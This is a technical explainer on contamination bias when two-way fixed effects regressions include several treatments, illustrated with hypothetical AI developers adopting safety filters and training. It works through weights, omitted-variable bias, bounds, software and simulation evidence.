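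A two-way fixed effects regression with two measures can estimate their separate effects if each measure has the same effect in every cell. If effects vary, the coefficient on a measure can put negative weights on some of that measure's own effects, as in a regression with a single measure. It can also pick up effects of the other measure.

### The coefficient with two measures

Each cell now has two indicators, D¹ᵢₜ and D²ᵢₜ, where the raised number is a label and not a power. The regression becomes

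Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β₁D¹ᵢₜ + β₂D²ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Each cell also has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of the measures. For example, Yᵢₜ(0,1) is the failure rate that developer i would have in period t with measure 2 but without measure 1. To interpret β₁, define the two effects as

τ¹ᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ(1, D²ᵢₜ) − Yᵢₜ(0, D²ᵢₜ),

τ²ᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ(0, 1) − Yᵢₜ(0, 0).

τ¹ᵢₜ is the effect of measure 1 with measure 2 held at its actual value in that cell, and its mean over the cells with measure 1 is the ATT. τ²ᵢₜ is the effect measure 2 would have at a developer without measure 1. At a developer with both measures, the two effects sum to the joint effect, because τ²ᵢₜ is the effect of adding measure 2 first and τ¹ᵢₜ is the effect of then adding measure 1.

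Let rᵢₜ be the residual from a regression of D¹ᵢₜ on the developer indicators, the period indicators and D²ᵢₜ. Theorem 1 of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille is that, in expectation,

β₁ = Σ wᵢₜτ¹ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 1) + Σ wᵢₜτ²ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 2),

with wᵢₜ = rᵢₜ / (sum of the residuals over the cells with measure 1).

The weights in the first sum, the own weights, add up to one. The weights in the second sum, the contamination weights, add up to zero. A cell with both measures has the same weight in both sums.

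The theorem assumes that no cell is empty, that developers are independent of one another, and that parallel trends holds for Yᵢₜ(0,0), the outcome with neither measure. Parallel trends must hold whatever a developer's adoption history for either measure, so it fails if a developer adopts measure 2 in response to a bad quarter, even if the analyst only cares about measure 1.

The proof follows the same steps as for one measure. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem,

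β₁ = Σ rᵢₜYᵢₜ / Σ rᵢₜD¹ᵢₜ,

where both sums run over all the cells. The definitions of the effects let us write the outcome in any cell as

Yᵢₜ = Yᵢₜ(0,0) + D¹ᵢₜτ¹ᵢₜ + D²ᵢₜτ²ᵢₜ.

Under parallel trends, the Yᵢₜ(0,0) terms drop out of the numerator in expectation, as they did with one measure, leaving Σ rᵢₜD¹ᵢₜτ¹ᵢₜ + Σ rᵢₜD²ᵢₜτ²ᵢₜ. Dividing this by the denominator, the sum of the residuals over the cells with measure 1, gives the theorem. The own weights sum to one because their total is the denominator divided by itself.

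The contamination weights sum to zero because the regression that produced the residuals included D²ᵢₜ. Least squares residuals are uncorrelated with every included variable, so Σ rᵢₜD²ᵢₜ = 0. If measure 2 has the same effect c in every cell that has it, the second sum is c times zero and there is no contamination. Including measure 2 in the regression therefore removes the part of its effect that all cells share, but differences in its effect between cells can still enter the coefficient on measure 1.

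### Developers that adopt both measures together

In a hypothetical example, four developers have neither measure in period 1. In period 2, A still has neither, B adopts measure 1, C adopts measure 2, and D adopts both. Without either measure, failures would have risen by one per 1,000 test conversations at all four. Measure 1 removes two failures per 1,000 at both B and D. Measure 2 removes ten at C but only two at D, perhaps because D's model already refused most of the requests that measure 2 blocks.

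| Developer | Adopts in period 2 | Change in failures | Weight in period 2 | Effect of measure 1 | Effect of measure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | +1 | −1/2 | | |
| B | measure 1 | −1 | 1/2 | −2 | |
| C | measure 2 | −9 | −1/2 | | −10 |
| D | both | −3 | 1/2 | −2 | −2 |

Half of the developers with measure 2 have measure 1, and so do half of the developers without measure 2. Including measure 2 therefore leaves the residuals of measure 1 unchanged, and the averages formula from the one-measure case still applies. The residuals in period 2 are 1/4 for B and D and −1/4 for A and C. Dividing them by 1/2, their sum over the two cells with measure 1, gives the weights in the table.

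The coefficient on measure 1 is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates:

β₁ = 1/2 × [(−1) − (+1)] + 1/2 × [(−3) − (−9)] = 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × (+6) = +2.

Comparing B with A gives −2, the correct effect. Comparing D with C gives +6. Both D and C adopt measure 2, and its effect would cancel out if it were the same at both. But measure 2 removes eight more failures at C than at D, which adds eight to the estimated effect of measure 1. In the theorem's terms, the own effects contribute 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × (−2) = −2, and the contamination term is 1/2 × (−2) − 1/2 × (−10) = +4, for a total of +2.

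The same regression gives −6 for measure 2. This equals measure 2's ATT, the mean of −10 and −2, because measure 1's effect does not vary and so cannot contaminate measure 2's coefficient. An analyst would conclude that measure 2 works and measure 1 does harm, although the two remove the same number of failures at D.

Checking for negative own weights would not have revealed the problem, because measure 1's own weights are both 1/2. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) treats negative weights and contamination as conceptually distinct problems. Contamination can arise even when assignment is as good as random given the control variables, in which case all the own weights are positive.

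Without D in the table, the coefficient would have been −2, the comparison of B with A. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille find no contamination when there are only two periods, no developer has either measure at the start, and no developer adopts both.

### Adding the interaction of the two measures

An analyst can try to deal with developers like D by adding the interaction D¹ᵢₜD²ᵢₜ, which is 1 only in cells with both measures, to the regression. The regression can then fit all four changes exactly, with a trend of +1 and coefficients of −2 on measure 1, −10 on measure 2 and +8 on the interaction. The coefficient on measure 1 now comes only from comparing B with A, so it is correct. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that this remedy works whenever there are two periods and no developer has either measure in the first.

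The corrected coefficient is the effect of measure 1 at B, which has measure 1 alone. It equals the ATT here only because measure 1 has the same effect at D. The +8 arises because measure 2 has a smaller effect at D. It is easy to misread as interference between the measures, but they don't interact.

The failure rates are consistent with both readings. Suppose instead that measure 2 alone would also have removed ten failures at D, and that adding measure 1 raised failures there by six. D's change would still be 1 − 10 + 6 = −3. The effects of measure 1 would then be −2 at B and +6 at D, its ATT would be +2, and the regression without the interaction would have been right. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs an assumption or more evidence about what measure 2 alone would have done at D.

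With more periods, or with developers that already have measures in the first period, adding the interaction no longer reliably removes the contamination. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that it made the contamination weights larger in a regression on two daycare rules in American states. One reason is that contamination can occur even when no developer has both measures.

### A control that already has the other measure

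Without any measure, developers E and F would each have 20 failures per 1,000 in all three periods. Measure 1, which E adopts in period 3, removes three of these failures in that period. Measure 2, which F adopts in period 2, removes two in that period and six in period 3.

| Developer | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20, no measure | 20, no measure | 17, measure 1 |
| F | 20, no measure | 18, measure 2 | 14, measure 2 |

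The coefficient on measure 1 compares the changes at E and F between periods 2 and 3:

β₁ = (17 − 20) − (14 − 18) = −3 + 4 = +1.

F serves as a control because neither of its indicators changes between those periods. The effect of measure 2 is still growing at F, however, so subtracting F's change wrongly counts that growth as background trend. The same error arises when an early adopter of a measure is the control for a late one, except that here the early adopter has a different measure.

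The residuals of measure 1 are zero in period 1. In periods 2 and 3 they are −1/4 and 1/4 at E, and 1/4 and −1/4 at F. The only cell with measure 1 is E in period 3, so we divide each residual by that cell's residual, 1/4. This gives an own weight of 1 on E in period 3, and contamination weights of 1 on F in period 2 and −1 on F in period 3. By the theorem, the coefficient on measure 1 is −3 + (−2) − (−6) = +1.

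The fitted constants show the same result. The regression has only one coefficient for measure 2, which least squares estimates as −2, although the measure's ATT is −4. The regression attributes the further fall of four failures at F to an industry-wide improvement in period 3. E's failures fell by only three, so E appears to deteriorate by one relative to that supposed trend.

If measure 2 had removed two failures in each period, the coefficient would have been −3, the true effect. If measure 2's effect had faded from −6 to −2, F would have recorded 20, 14 and 18, and the coefficient would have been −3 − 4 = −7. A measure adopted later at another company can therefore look useless if an earlier filter improves with tuning, or much more effective than it is if users learn to evade that filter.

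Adding the interaction changes nothing in this table, because no cell has both measures, so the product is zero everywhere. A regression with measure 1 alone has no negative weights if every adopter of measure 1 adopts it on the same date and some developers never do. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that including measure 2 in the regression can make some of measure 1's own weights negative if some of those adopters add measure 2 later.

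### Three or more measures

With three or more measures, the coefficient on measure 1 can be wrong even if every measure works identically at every developer in every period. The cause is overlap among the other measures. Write τᵒᵢₜ for the joint effect of all the other measures that a cell has, compared with none of them, at a developer without measure 1. Let τ¹ᵢₜ again be the effect of measure 1 with the others left as they are, and let rᵢₜ be the residual of D¹ᵢₜ after a regression on the fixed effects and all the other measures. Theorem 2 of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille is that, in expectation,

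β₁ = Σ wᵢₜτ¹ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 1) + Σ wᵢₜτᵒᵢₜ (over the cells with any other measure).

The own weights still sum to one. The contamination weights sum to zero if no cell has more than one of the other measures, but otherwise they may not.

With three measures in the regression, least squares makes the residuals sum to zero over the cells with measure 2, and separately over the cells with measure 3. Adding those two sums counts each cell with both measures twice. Subtracting one copy leaves the sum over cells with either measure, so the contamination weights sum to minus the total weight of the cells with both. If that total is not zero, contamination may not cancel even when effects are constant.

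For example, let measure 1 be training against known attacks, measure 2 a filter on users' requests and measure 3 a filter on the model's answers. Training always removes two failures. Each filter removes four on its own, but the two together remove only five, because they catch many of the same conversations. There is no background trend, and no developer has any of these measures in period 1.

| Developer | Adopts in period 2 | Change in failures | Weight in period 2 |
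|---|---|---|---|
| G | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| H | request filter | −4 | −1 |
| J | answer filter | −4 | −1 |
| L | training and both filters | −7 | 1 |

The coefficient on training is 0 + 4 + 4 − 7 = +1, although training removes two failures at L, the only developer that uses it. One filter removes four failures at H and the other removes four at J, so the regression predicts that the two together remove eight at L. They remove only five, and the regression attributes the three additional failures to training. The contamination weights are −1 at H, −1 at J and 1 at L. They sum to −1 and contribute 4 + 4 − 5 = +3 to the coefficient.

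When measures reinforce one another, the estimate shifts in the opposite direction. If the two filters together removed 11 failures, L's change would be −13 and the coefficient on training would be 8 − 13 = −5, more than twice the true reduction.

Corollary 1 gives a condition that rules out this kind of error. If the joint effect of the other measures in each cell is the sum of their separate effects, so that they neither replace nor reinforce one another, the second sum splits into one sum for each of the other measures:

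β₁ = Σ wᵢₜτ¹ᵢₜ + Σ wᵢₜδ²ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 2) + Σ wᵢₜδ³ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 3) + …

Here δ²ᵢₜ and δ³ᵢₜ are the separate effects of measures 2 and 3. The contamination weights now sum to zero for each of these measures separately, so either one drops out of the coefficient if its effect is constant. The condition restricts only how the effects of the other measures combine. Measure 1 may still work better or worse when they are in place, because τ¹ᵢₜ is defined with the other measures at their actual values.

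When the condition fails, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille regard the regression as misspecified, since it should include the interactions. Including them may be impossible in a small panel, as the table with L shows. L is the only developer with both filters and the only one with the training, so the interaction of the filters is identical to the indicator for training. Separating their effects would require another developer that has both filters but not the training.

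### One measure split by length of exposure

Contamination can also affect studies of a single measure, because analysts often split it into several indicators. An event-study regression has one indicator for the period of adoption, another for the period after it, and so on. Each length of exposure gets its own coefficient, which seems to suit effects that grow or fade. Most event-study regressions also include indicators for periods before adoption. If parallel trends holds and the measure has no effect in advance, the coefficients on these earlier indicators should be zero, so researchers use them to test those assumptions.

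A cell can have only one length of exposure, so the indicators for different lengths are like separate measures that no developer ever has at the same time. Sun and Abraham (2021), in *Estimating dynamic treatment effects in event studies with heterogeneous treatment effects*, proved that effects at other lengths of exposure can contaminate each coefficient. The weights on effects at the coefficient's own length sum to one, and the weights for each other length in the regression sum to zero. For the periods that the regression leaves out as a baseline, usually the one just before adoption, the weights sum to minus one, but these periods add nothing to the coefficient if the measure has no effect that early.

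The contamination disappears if the effect follows the same path after adoption in every group of adopters, early or late, even if it grows or fades over time. This condition fails if, for example, later adopters get a better version of a filter.

The developers P and Q from the one-measure example can show the size of the problem. P adopts in period 2, with effects of −1 and then −6, and Q adopts in period 3, with an effect of −2. Add one developer that never adopts and stays at 20 failures throughout. An event-study regression that leaves out the period just before adoption gives these coefficients:

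| Time relative to adoption | Mean true effect | Coefficient | How the coefficient arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| two periods before | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 × (−1) − 0.4 × (−2) |
| period of adoption | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × (−2) |
| one period after | −6 | −6.1 | −6 − 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) |

These estimates are far more useful than the single coefficient of −1.5 that the ordinary regression gives for the same data, but the +0.4 is spurious. Only Q is observed two periods before adoption, so an analyst would take the +0.4 as a sign that Q's failures were already falling before it adopted the measure, when they were not. This estimate is 0.4 times the difference between the two first-period effects. If Q's first-period effect had been −11 instead of −2, the false pre-trend would have been +4.

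As de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point out in their survey, the coefficient can also be zero when parallel trends fails, because the contamination happens to offset the real difference in trends. When effects vary between adopters, neither a zero nor a nonzero coefficient therefore reliably shows whether parallel trends holds. Neither grouping distant periods into one indicator nor restricting the data to the same window around each adoption solves this.

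How much this changes a study's conclusions depends on the data. Sun and Abraham re-estimated the effects of a hospital stay on Americans' medical spending and earnings, and still found that earnings fell substantially and out-of-pocket spending rose temporarily. But some of the two-way fixed effects estimates lay outside the range of the underlying effects, which is impossible for an average with no negative weights.

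### One measure split by type of developer

Analysts also commonly run a regression to test whether a measure works better for one type of developer than for another. They multiply the measure's indicator by an indicator for each type and include both products. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille use the example of a policy with separate coefficients for rich and poor counties, and show that effects in poor counties can contaminate the coefficient for rich ones.

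The table for E and F contains such a case if measures 1 and 2 are the same filter, E offers its model only through its own service, and F publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A regression with a separate filter effect for each type of developer gives +1 for developers like E, even though the filter removed three failures there, because the growing effect at F enters E's coefficient through the shared period constants.

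The remedy is to give each type its own period constants, which amounts to running a separate regression for each type. Effects at the other type then cannot enter the coefficient, although negative own weights may remain. But each type needs its own controls. With one developer of each type, as here, separate period constants would fit every change exactly, so the filter's effect could not be estimated.

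### Computing the weights from adoption data

As with one measure, an analyst needs only the adoption dates to compute these weights. The analyst first regresses the indicator for the measure of interest on the developer indicators, the period indicators and the indicators for the other measures, then divides each residual by the sum of the residuals over the cells with the measure of interest. The results for those cells are the own weights, and the results for the cells with each other measure are that measure's contamination weights. If the original regression weights cells by their number of observations, the analyst has to do the same in both steps.

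The program twowayfeweights, which ERC Really Credible's *Open-Source Econometrics* offers for Stata and R, computes the weights in the two-way fixed effects coefficient automatically. The R manual, *Estimation of the Weights Attached to the Two-Way Fixed Effects Regressions* (Ciccia, Knau and colleagues, 2024), describes the option other_treatments, in which the user lists the other measures. The program then reports the number of positive and negative weights and the sum of each group, for the measure of interest and for the others. It can also save each cell's weight to a file.

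The option works only for the basic fixed-effects regression under parallel trends. With several measures, the program doesn't report the smallest spread of effects that could make the coefficient compatible with an ATT of zero, because that calculation doesn't account for contamination from the other measures.

The manual also describes an option for control variables, whose decomposition has no contamination term. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille advise treating any variable that affects the outcome as a treatment, which for an AI developer would include every other safety measure. Listing a second filter as a control would give the same own weights but would not show the contamination weights.

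For event studies, a companion Stata program, eventstudyweights, computes similar weights by a slightly different method. For each group of adopters and each length of exposure, it creates an indicator for the matching cells and regresses it on the original regression's fixed effects and exposure indicators. The coefficients from these regressions are the weights.

For measures that a developer either has or lacks, the reported contamination weights give a simple bound. The weights on another measure sum to zero, so that measure's contribution to the coefficient cannot exceed the sum of its positive weights times the gap between its largest and smallest effects. For A to D, the positive weights sum to 1/2 and the gap is 8, so the bound is 4. For E and F, the sum is 1 and the gap is 4, so the bound is again 4. The contamination equals the bound in both examples. An analyst who thinks a filter's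 effect varies by no more than two failures per 1,000 can multiply that range by the sum of the positive weights to decide whether contamination could matter.

However, the bound covers only differences in each measure's separate effect, because the program reports the weights of Corollary 1, which sum to zero for each measure even if the measures overlap. For developers G to L, the reported weights are −1 and 1 on the request filter, and the same on the answer filter. If each filter's separate effect is constant, these effects cancel, yet the coefficient on training is still off by three. The analyst can check for this by adding up the saved weights over the cells that have both filters. Here the only such cell is L in period 2, with a weight of 1, so the whole shortfall of three failures enters the coefficient.

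Contamination weights can be large in real data. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille applied the decomposition to a study by Hotz and Xiao of American daycare regulation, with data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia in 1987, 1992 and 1997. The regression relates the revenue of home daycare providers to two rules for daycare centers: the minimum years of schooling for a director and the minimum staff-to-child ratio. It also includes an indicator for the absence of each rule. In the coefficient on schooling, 83 of the 127 own weights are negative, and the negative weights sum to −6.897. The positive contamination weights from the staff ratio sum to 0.160 and the negative ones to −0.160. In the coefficient on the staff ratio, the corresponding sums for the contamination weights from schooling are 246.222 and −246.222.

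The gap between 0.160 and 246.222 is partly due to their units. For rules with many levels, the theorem uses the effect per unit of the rule. One unit of schooling is a year, whereas one unit of the staff ratio is a whole member of staff per child, and the strictest rule in the data requires only a third of that. If the staff ratio is instead measured in steps of one-twelfth, which is the difference between one member of staff for four children and one for three, 0.160 becomes about 1.9 and 246.222 becomes about 20.5. Even then, the coefficient on the staff ratio adds roughly 20 times the effect of a year of schooling in some states and years and subtracts as much in others.

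## Controlling for the other measures or leaving them out

Contamination is a reason to drop the other measures from the regression, but the usual advice is to include any variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with the measure of interest, because omitting it biases the coefficient. That advice is right if each measure has the same effect in every cell. If effects vary, omitting another measure can bias the coefficient even when the two measures are uncorrelated, and including it can make the bias larger.

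### Omitted-variable bias when effects are constant

Econometricians call the regression with the other measures the long regression and the one without them the short regression. We can compare them using developers A, B and D from the earlier two-period example. A adopts nothing, B adopts measure 1 and D adopts both measures, while background failures rise by one per 1,000 everywhere. We now assume that measure 1 always removes two failures per 1,000 and measure 2 always removes four, so failures per 1,000 change by +1 at A, −1 at B and −5 at D.

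The long regression fits these three changes exactly and gives the correct effect of measure 1, −2. The short regression compares the average change at B and D with the change at A:

[(−1) + (−5)]/2 − (+1) = −4.

The extra −2 is omitted-variable bias. In any data set,

short coefficient = long coefficient + δ × (long coefficient on measure 2),

where δ is the coefficient on measure 1 in a regression of measure 2 on measure 1 and the fixed effects. Here half of the developers that adopt measure 1 also adopt measure 2, and none of the others do, so δ is 1/2 and the bias is 1/2 × (−4) = −2. Statisticians know the result as Cochran's formula, a name that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits to David Cox.

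Omitting a second policy can change a study's conclusion. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (Tsai, 2024) re-estimated the effect of minimum-wage increases on teenage employment in American states between 2010 and 2020. States that raised their minimum wage were also more likely to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance program. When Tsai ignored the expansion, teenage employment appeared to fall by 2.973 percentage points in the year after an increase. Allowing for the expansion reduced the estimated fall to 1.087 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Both estimates came from newer methods that let the effect of the minimum wage vary between states and over time, so those methods alone do not solve the problem of an omitted policy.

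### Bias without correlation

Cochran's formula gives the gap between the short and long coefficients. That gap is the bias of the short coefficient only if the long one is right, which it may not be when effects vary. Theorem 3 of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille therefore compares the short coefficient with the effects themselves. Let rˢᵢₜ be the residual of D¹ᵢₜ after a regression on the developer and period indicators alone. Under the same assumptions as for the long regression, in expectation,

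β₁ˢ = Σ wˢᵢₜτ¹ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 1) + Σ wˢᵢₜτ²ᵢₜ (over the cells with measure 2),

with wˢᵢₜ = rˢᵢₜ / (sum of these residuals over the cells with measure 1).

The weights in the first sum add up to one, as before. The weights in the second sum add up to δ, which need not be zero because the short regression does not include measure 2. If measure 2 has the same effect c in every cell that has it, the second sum is δc, the ordinary omitted-variable bias. If its effect varies across cells, the second sum can differ from zero even when δ is zero.

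The full example with A, B, C and D is such a case. Measure 1 removes two failures at both B and D, while measure 2 removes ten at C and two at D. Adoption of the two measures is uncorrelated, so δ is zero. The short regression compares the average change at B and D with the average change at A and C:

[(−1) + (−3)]/2 − [(+1) + (−9)]/2 = −2 + 4 = +2.

The coefficient from the long regression was also +2. An analyst could confirm that the two measures are uncorrelated, add measure 2 as a robustness check, and find that the coefficient does not change. Both estimates would still be off by four failures per 1,000.

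The short regression avoids this bias if measure 2's contribution to each cell, D²ᵢₜτ²ᵢₜ, is uncorrelated with the residual of measure 1. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille call this a strong condition. No one can test it, because the data do not contain the individual effects. Randomly assigning measure 1 would make the condition hold on average.

### Why including a measure can increase the bias

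In the example with E and F, E adopts measure 1, which removes three failures, in period 3, and F adopts measure 2 in period 2. In the next table, only the effect of measure 2 at F changes.

| Effect of measure 2 in periods 2 and 3 | Failures at F | Long coefficient | Short coefficient | True effect of measure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows from −2 to −6 | 20, 18, 14 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| stays at −4 | 20, 16, 16 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
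| fades from −6 to −2 | 20, 14, 18 | −7 | −4 | −3 |

The long regression is exactly right when the effect is constant, and it is closer than the short regression when the effect grows. When the effect fades, the short regression is off by one failure and the long regression by four.

The long regression compares period 3 with period 2 alone, because F has measure 2 in both periods, while the short regression compares period 3 with the average of periods 1 and 2. When measure 2 fades, F's failures rise by four from period 2 to period 3, and the long regression treats all four as background trend. In the short regression, F's baseline is 17, the average of 20 and 14, so the rise is only one.

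Measure 2 has effect a at F in period 2 and effect b in period 3. The long coefficient is off by a − b and the short one by a/2 − b. If a and b have the same sign, the short coefficient is closer to the true value whenever the effect fades by more than a quarter between the two periods, and it is exactly right if the effect halves.

More generally, including measure 2 leaves less unexplained variation in the adoption of measure 1. Each weight is a residual divided by the sum of squared residuals, so the squared weights over all cells add up to one divided by that sum. Adding a measure can never increase the sum of squared residuals, so it can never reduce the sum of squared weights. For E and F, the squared weights add up to 3 in the short regression and 4 in the long one. Including measure 2 can therefore put larger weights on the differences in its effect between cells. It also makes the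 estimate noisier. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the coefficient rises by a third in this example.

A small denominator can also increase bias when effects are constant. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) discusses variables that influence adoption but have no other connection to the outcome. In a linear model, controlling for one of them increases any existing confounding bias. Suppose some developers bought a filter because the vendor offered a discount and others because they had just had a bad quarter. Controlling for the discount removes variation in adoption that doesn't cause bias, so the bad quarters account for a larger share of what remains.

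### Comparing the worst cases

An analyst who does not know how effects vary can compare the largest bias that each regression could have. Corollary 2 of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille assumes that every effect of either measure, in every cell, is at most B in size. If n₁ cells have measure 1, then

|β₁ − ATT| ≤ B × [Σ |wᵢₜ − 1/n₁| (over the cells with measure 1) + Σ |wᵢₜ| (over the cells with measure 2)].

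The same bound holds for the short regression with the short weights. The first sum allows for unequal own weights and the second for effects of the other measure. Each bound is exact for some pattern of effects. Both bounds are proportional to B, so an analyst can compare them using only the adoption dates.

For E and F, only one cell has measure 1, and the weight on its effect is 1 in both regressions, so the first sum is zero. The weights on measure 2's effects are 1 and −1 in the long regression and 1/2 and −1 in the short one. The worst-case bias is therefore 2B for the long regression and 1.5B for the short one, which favors the short regression. But the long coefficient is closer to the truth when measure 2's effect grows from −2 to −6. An analyst can use the bounds to compare the risk of a large error, but not to determine which estimate is closer in a given case. The gap in risk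 is much larger in the daycare data, where the worst-case bias is 20.741B for the long regression and 4.233B for the short one.

The ranking also depends on the analyst's assumptions. The long regression's bias reaches 2B only if measure 2 adds B failures in one period and removes B in the next. Suppose the analyst also assumes that the measure's effects in the two periods differ by no more than V. The worst-case bias is then V for the long regression and (B + V)/2 for the short one, so the long regression is safer whenever V is less than B. With B = 6 and V = 4, the worst cases are 4 for the long regression and 5 for the short one, compared with 12 and 9 without the limit on variation. An analyst who is sure that a filter always helps and that its effect is fairly steady therefore has a good reason to include it.

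*Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) takes a similar approach for other regressions, but bounds the variance of effects instead of their size. In *Choosing an analytic approach* (2025), Stone, Schuler and colleagues recommend first examining outcomes separately by state and by adoption date to judge how much effects are likely to vary.

Using the same limit B on the size of both measures' effects can also mislead. In the table with only A, B and D, the long regression puts all its weight on the effect of measure 1 at developer B and none on the effect at D, so its worst-case bias is B. The short regression weights those two effects equally but adds half of measure 2's effect at D, so its worst-case bias is B/2. The short regression therefore looks better, even though its coefficient is wrong whenever measure 2 has any effect at D. If measure 1's effects are at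 most 2 in size and measure 2's at most 10, the worst-case biases become 2 for the long regression and 5 for the short one. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille allow for separate limits like these, but the analyst then has to decide how large one limit is relative to the other.

### Measure or covariate

The formulas above treat the second variable as a measure, meaning it changes the outcome. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille use "covariate" for a variable that is only correlated with the outcome. A second filter is a measure because it blocks answers. The number of safety engineering jobs a company advertises might be a covariate. It could rise as failures fall, because both reflect the company's priorities, but an advertisement does not change what a model answers.

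The regression and its coefficient on measure 1 are the same whether the other measures are called treatments or covariates. The choice changes the assumption about trends, and therefore what the coefficient means. For a covariate, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille assume that, without measure 1, each developer's expected outcome would change by a common amount plus γ times the change in its covariate, with the same γ for every developer. Under that assumption, the coefficient is a weighted sum of measure 1's effects alone.

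In the example with A to D, an analyst who labels measure 2 a covariate would calculate γ as −10, because failures changed by +1 at A and −9 at C. The analyst would then infer that D's failures would also have changed by −9 without measure 1. They changed by −3, so the analyst would conclude that measure 1 added six failures at D. It removed two at B, so its average effect would be +2, the same as the regression estimate.

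An analyst who labels measure 2 a measure would accept that it may work less well at D than at C, and could read the same +2 as an average effect of −2 plus contamination of +4. As before, the analyst cannot tell from the failure rates which reading is right. The two readings are guaranteed to match only if measure 2 has the same effect in every cell.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille warn that adding covariates other than the safety measures can make negative own weights more common, even if it makes the assumption about trends more plausible. Controlling for something that the measure itself changes, such as the number of answers a filter blocks, can remove part of the effect being estimated. The regression also adjusts only for changes in a covariate. If large companies improve faster than small ones, controlling for company size doesn't correct for that difference among companies whose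 size stays the same. *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) calls the resulting error hidden linearity bias.

The distinction also matters for unrecorded measures. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026) derives the bias from an unobserved variable with two groups and two periods. Apart from a scale factor that can be estimated from the data, the bias is the product of three quantities: how strongly the variable predicts adoption, how much of the control group's trend it explains, and how closely those two influences align.

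They illustrate the formula with observed variables by comparing teenage employment in 584 American counties whose states raised the minimum wage in 2007 with teenage employment in 1,377 counties whose states had not. Adjusting for county characteristics moved the estimate only from −2.77 to −3.66 percent. The two groups of counties were very different, but the characteristics explained just 1.4 percent of the variation in trends among the control counties.

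An analyst can use this formula to judge how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a result. But it assumes parallel trends between developers with the same value of the omitted variable, so it treats another safety measure as a covariate. If measure 2 were the omitted variable for A to D, it would not predict adoption of measure 1, so the formula would give a bias of zero. The estimate would still be off by four, because measure 2 has different effects at C and D.

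### A simulation with two state policies

Researchers often leave the other policies out. *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies* (Griffin, Schuler and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 145 studies of American opioid policies, 94 of which controlled for no other policy. The paper also reports a simulation of how much leaving them out matters.

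Griffin and colleagues started with real opioid death rates for the 50 states from 1999 to 2016, which served as the outcomes without any policy. In each simulated data set, they picked 5 or 30 states at random to adopt two invented policies and added known effects to those states' death rates. The other states adopted neither policy. The two adoption dates were about 0–1, 3–4, 6–7 or 9–10 years apart. They also varied the size of the effects, the order of the policies and whether the effects arrived at once or over three years. They generated 5,000 data sets for each combination.

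The study analyzed the data with a two-way fixed effects regression and with an autoregressive model, which uses the previous year's death rate instead of the state constants. In the main comparison, 30 states adopted both policies in random order, and each policy immediately cut deaths by 10 percent.

| Years between the policies | Bias with the second policy omitted, fixed effects | Bias with the second policy omitted, autoregressive | Bias with both policies included, autoregressive |
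|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 90% | 82% | under 2% |
| 3–4 | 45% | about −7% | under 2% |

With a bias of 90 percent, a policy that cut deaths by 10 percent appeared to cut them by about 19 percent, because the estimate also included nearly all of the second policy's effect.

Including the second policy made the estimates less precise. Their variance was notably higher when the policies came within a year of each other than when they were at least three years apart. The fixed effects regression showed the same pattern but generally had more bias and a higher variance than the autoregressive model. Griffin and colleagues suggest a gap between policies of at least three to four years for the autoregressive model and six to seven for fixed effects. Safety measures that a developer introduces with the same model release have no gap between them.

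The order of the policies also affected the estimates. When the same policy always came first and the other followed within a year, the autoregressive model with both policies overestimated the effect of the first by 11 to 23 percent and underestimated the effect of the second by 6 to 24 percent. No state had the second policy alone, so there was less information for separating the two effects. Adding states that adopted only one of the policies reduced the bias and the variance.

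These results support including the second policy, but the simulation gave each policy the same effect in every state. The effects were also constant over time, except in the variant where they grew over three years, and there the models used policy variables that grew in the same way. With constant effects, the contamination term in the long regression is zero, so the simulation measured the error from leaving out the second policy but could not have detected the bias that including it adds when effects vary. *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations* (Griswold, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later simulation in which policy effects changed over time in four patterns. None of the seven estimation methods it compared performed best across all four.

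## Estimators that compare only developers whose other measures stay the same

The long and short regressions are both flawed because they use developers as controls while those developers' other measures are changing or still taking effect. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille propose an estimator that avoids this problem. It compares only developers that have just changed a single measure with developers that started from the same measures and changed none of them. Many cells have no such comparison, so the estimate may describe only a few developers.

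### The estimator step by step

To estimate the effect of measure 1, the analyst does the following:

1. Find every cell in which measure 1 has just changed, on or off, while the developer's other measures are the same as in the previous period.
2. For each of these cells, look for clean controls, which are developers that had exactly the same measures in the previous period and have changed none of them since. Discard the cell if there are none. The cells that remain are the switchers.
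3. Take the change in failures at each switcher since the previous period and subtract the average change at its clean controls. If the switcher dropped the measure instead of adopting it, reverse the sign.
4. Average the results over all the switchers.

For a developer i that adopts the measure in period t, step 3 gives

(Yᵢₜ − Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁) − (average of Yⱼₜ − Yⱼ,ₜ₋₁ over the clean controls j).

If a measure has several levels, the controls must start at the same level as the developer that changes it, and the analyst divides the result by the average size of the change.

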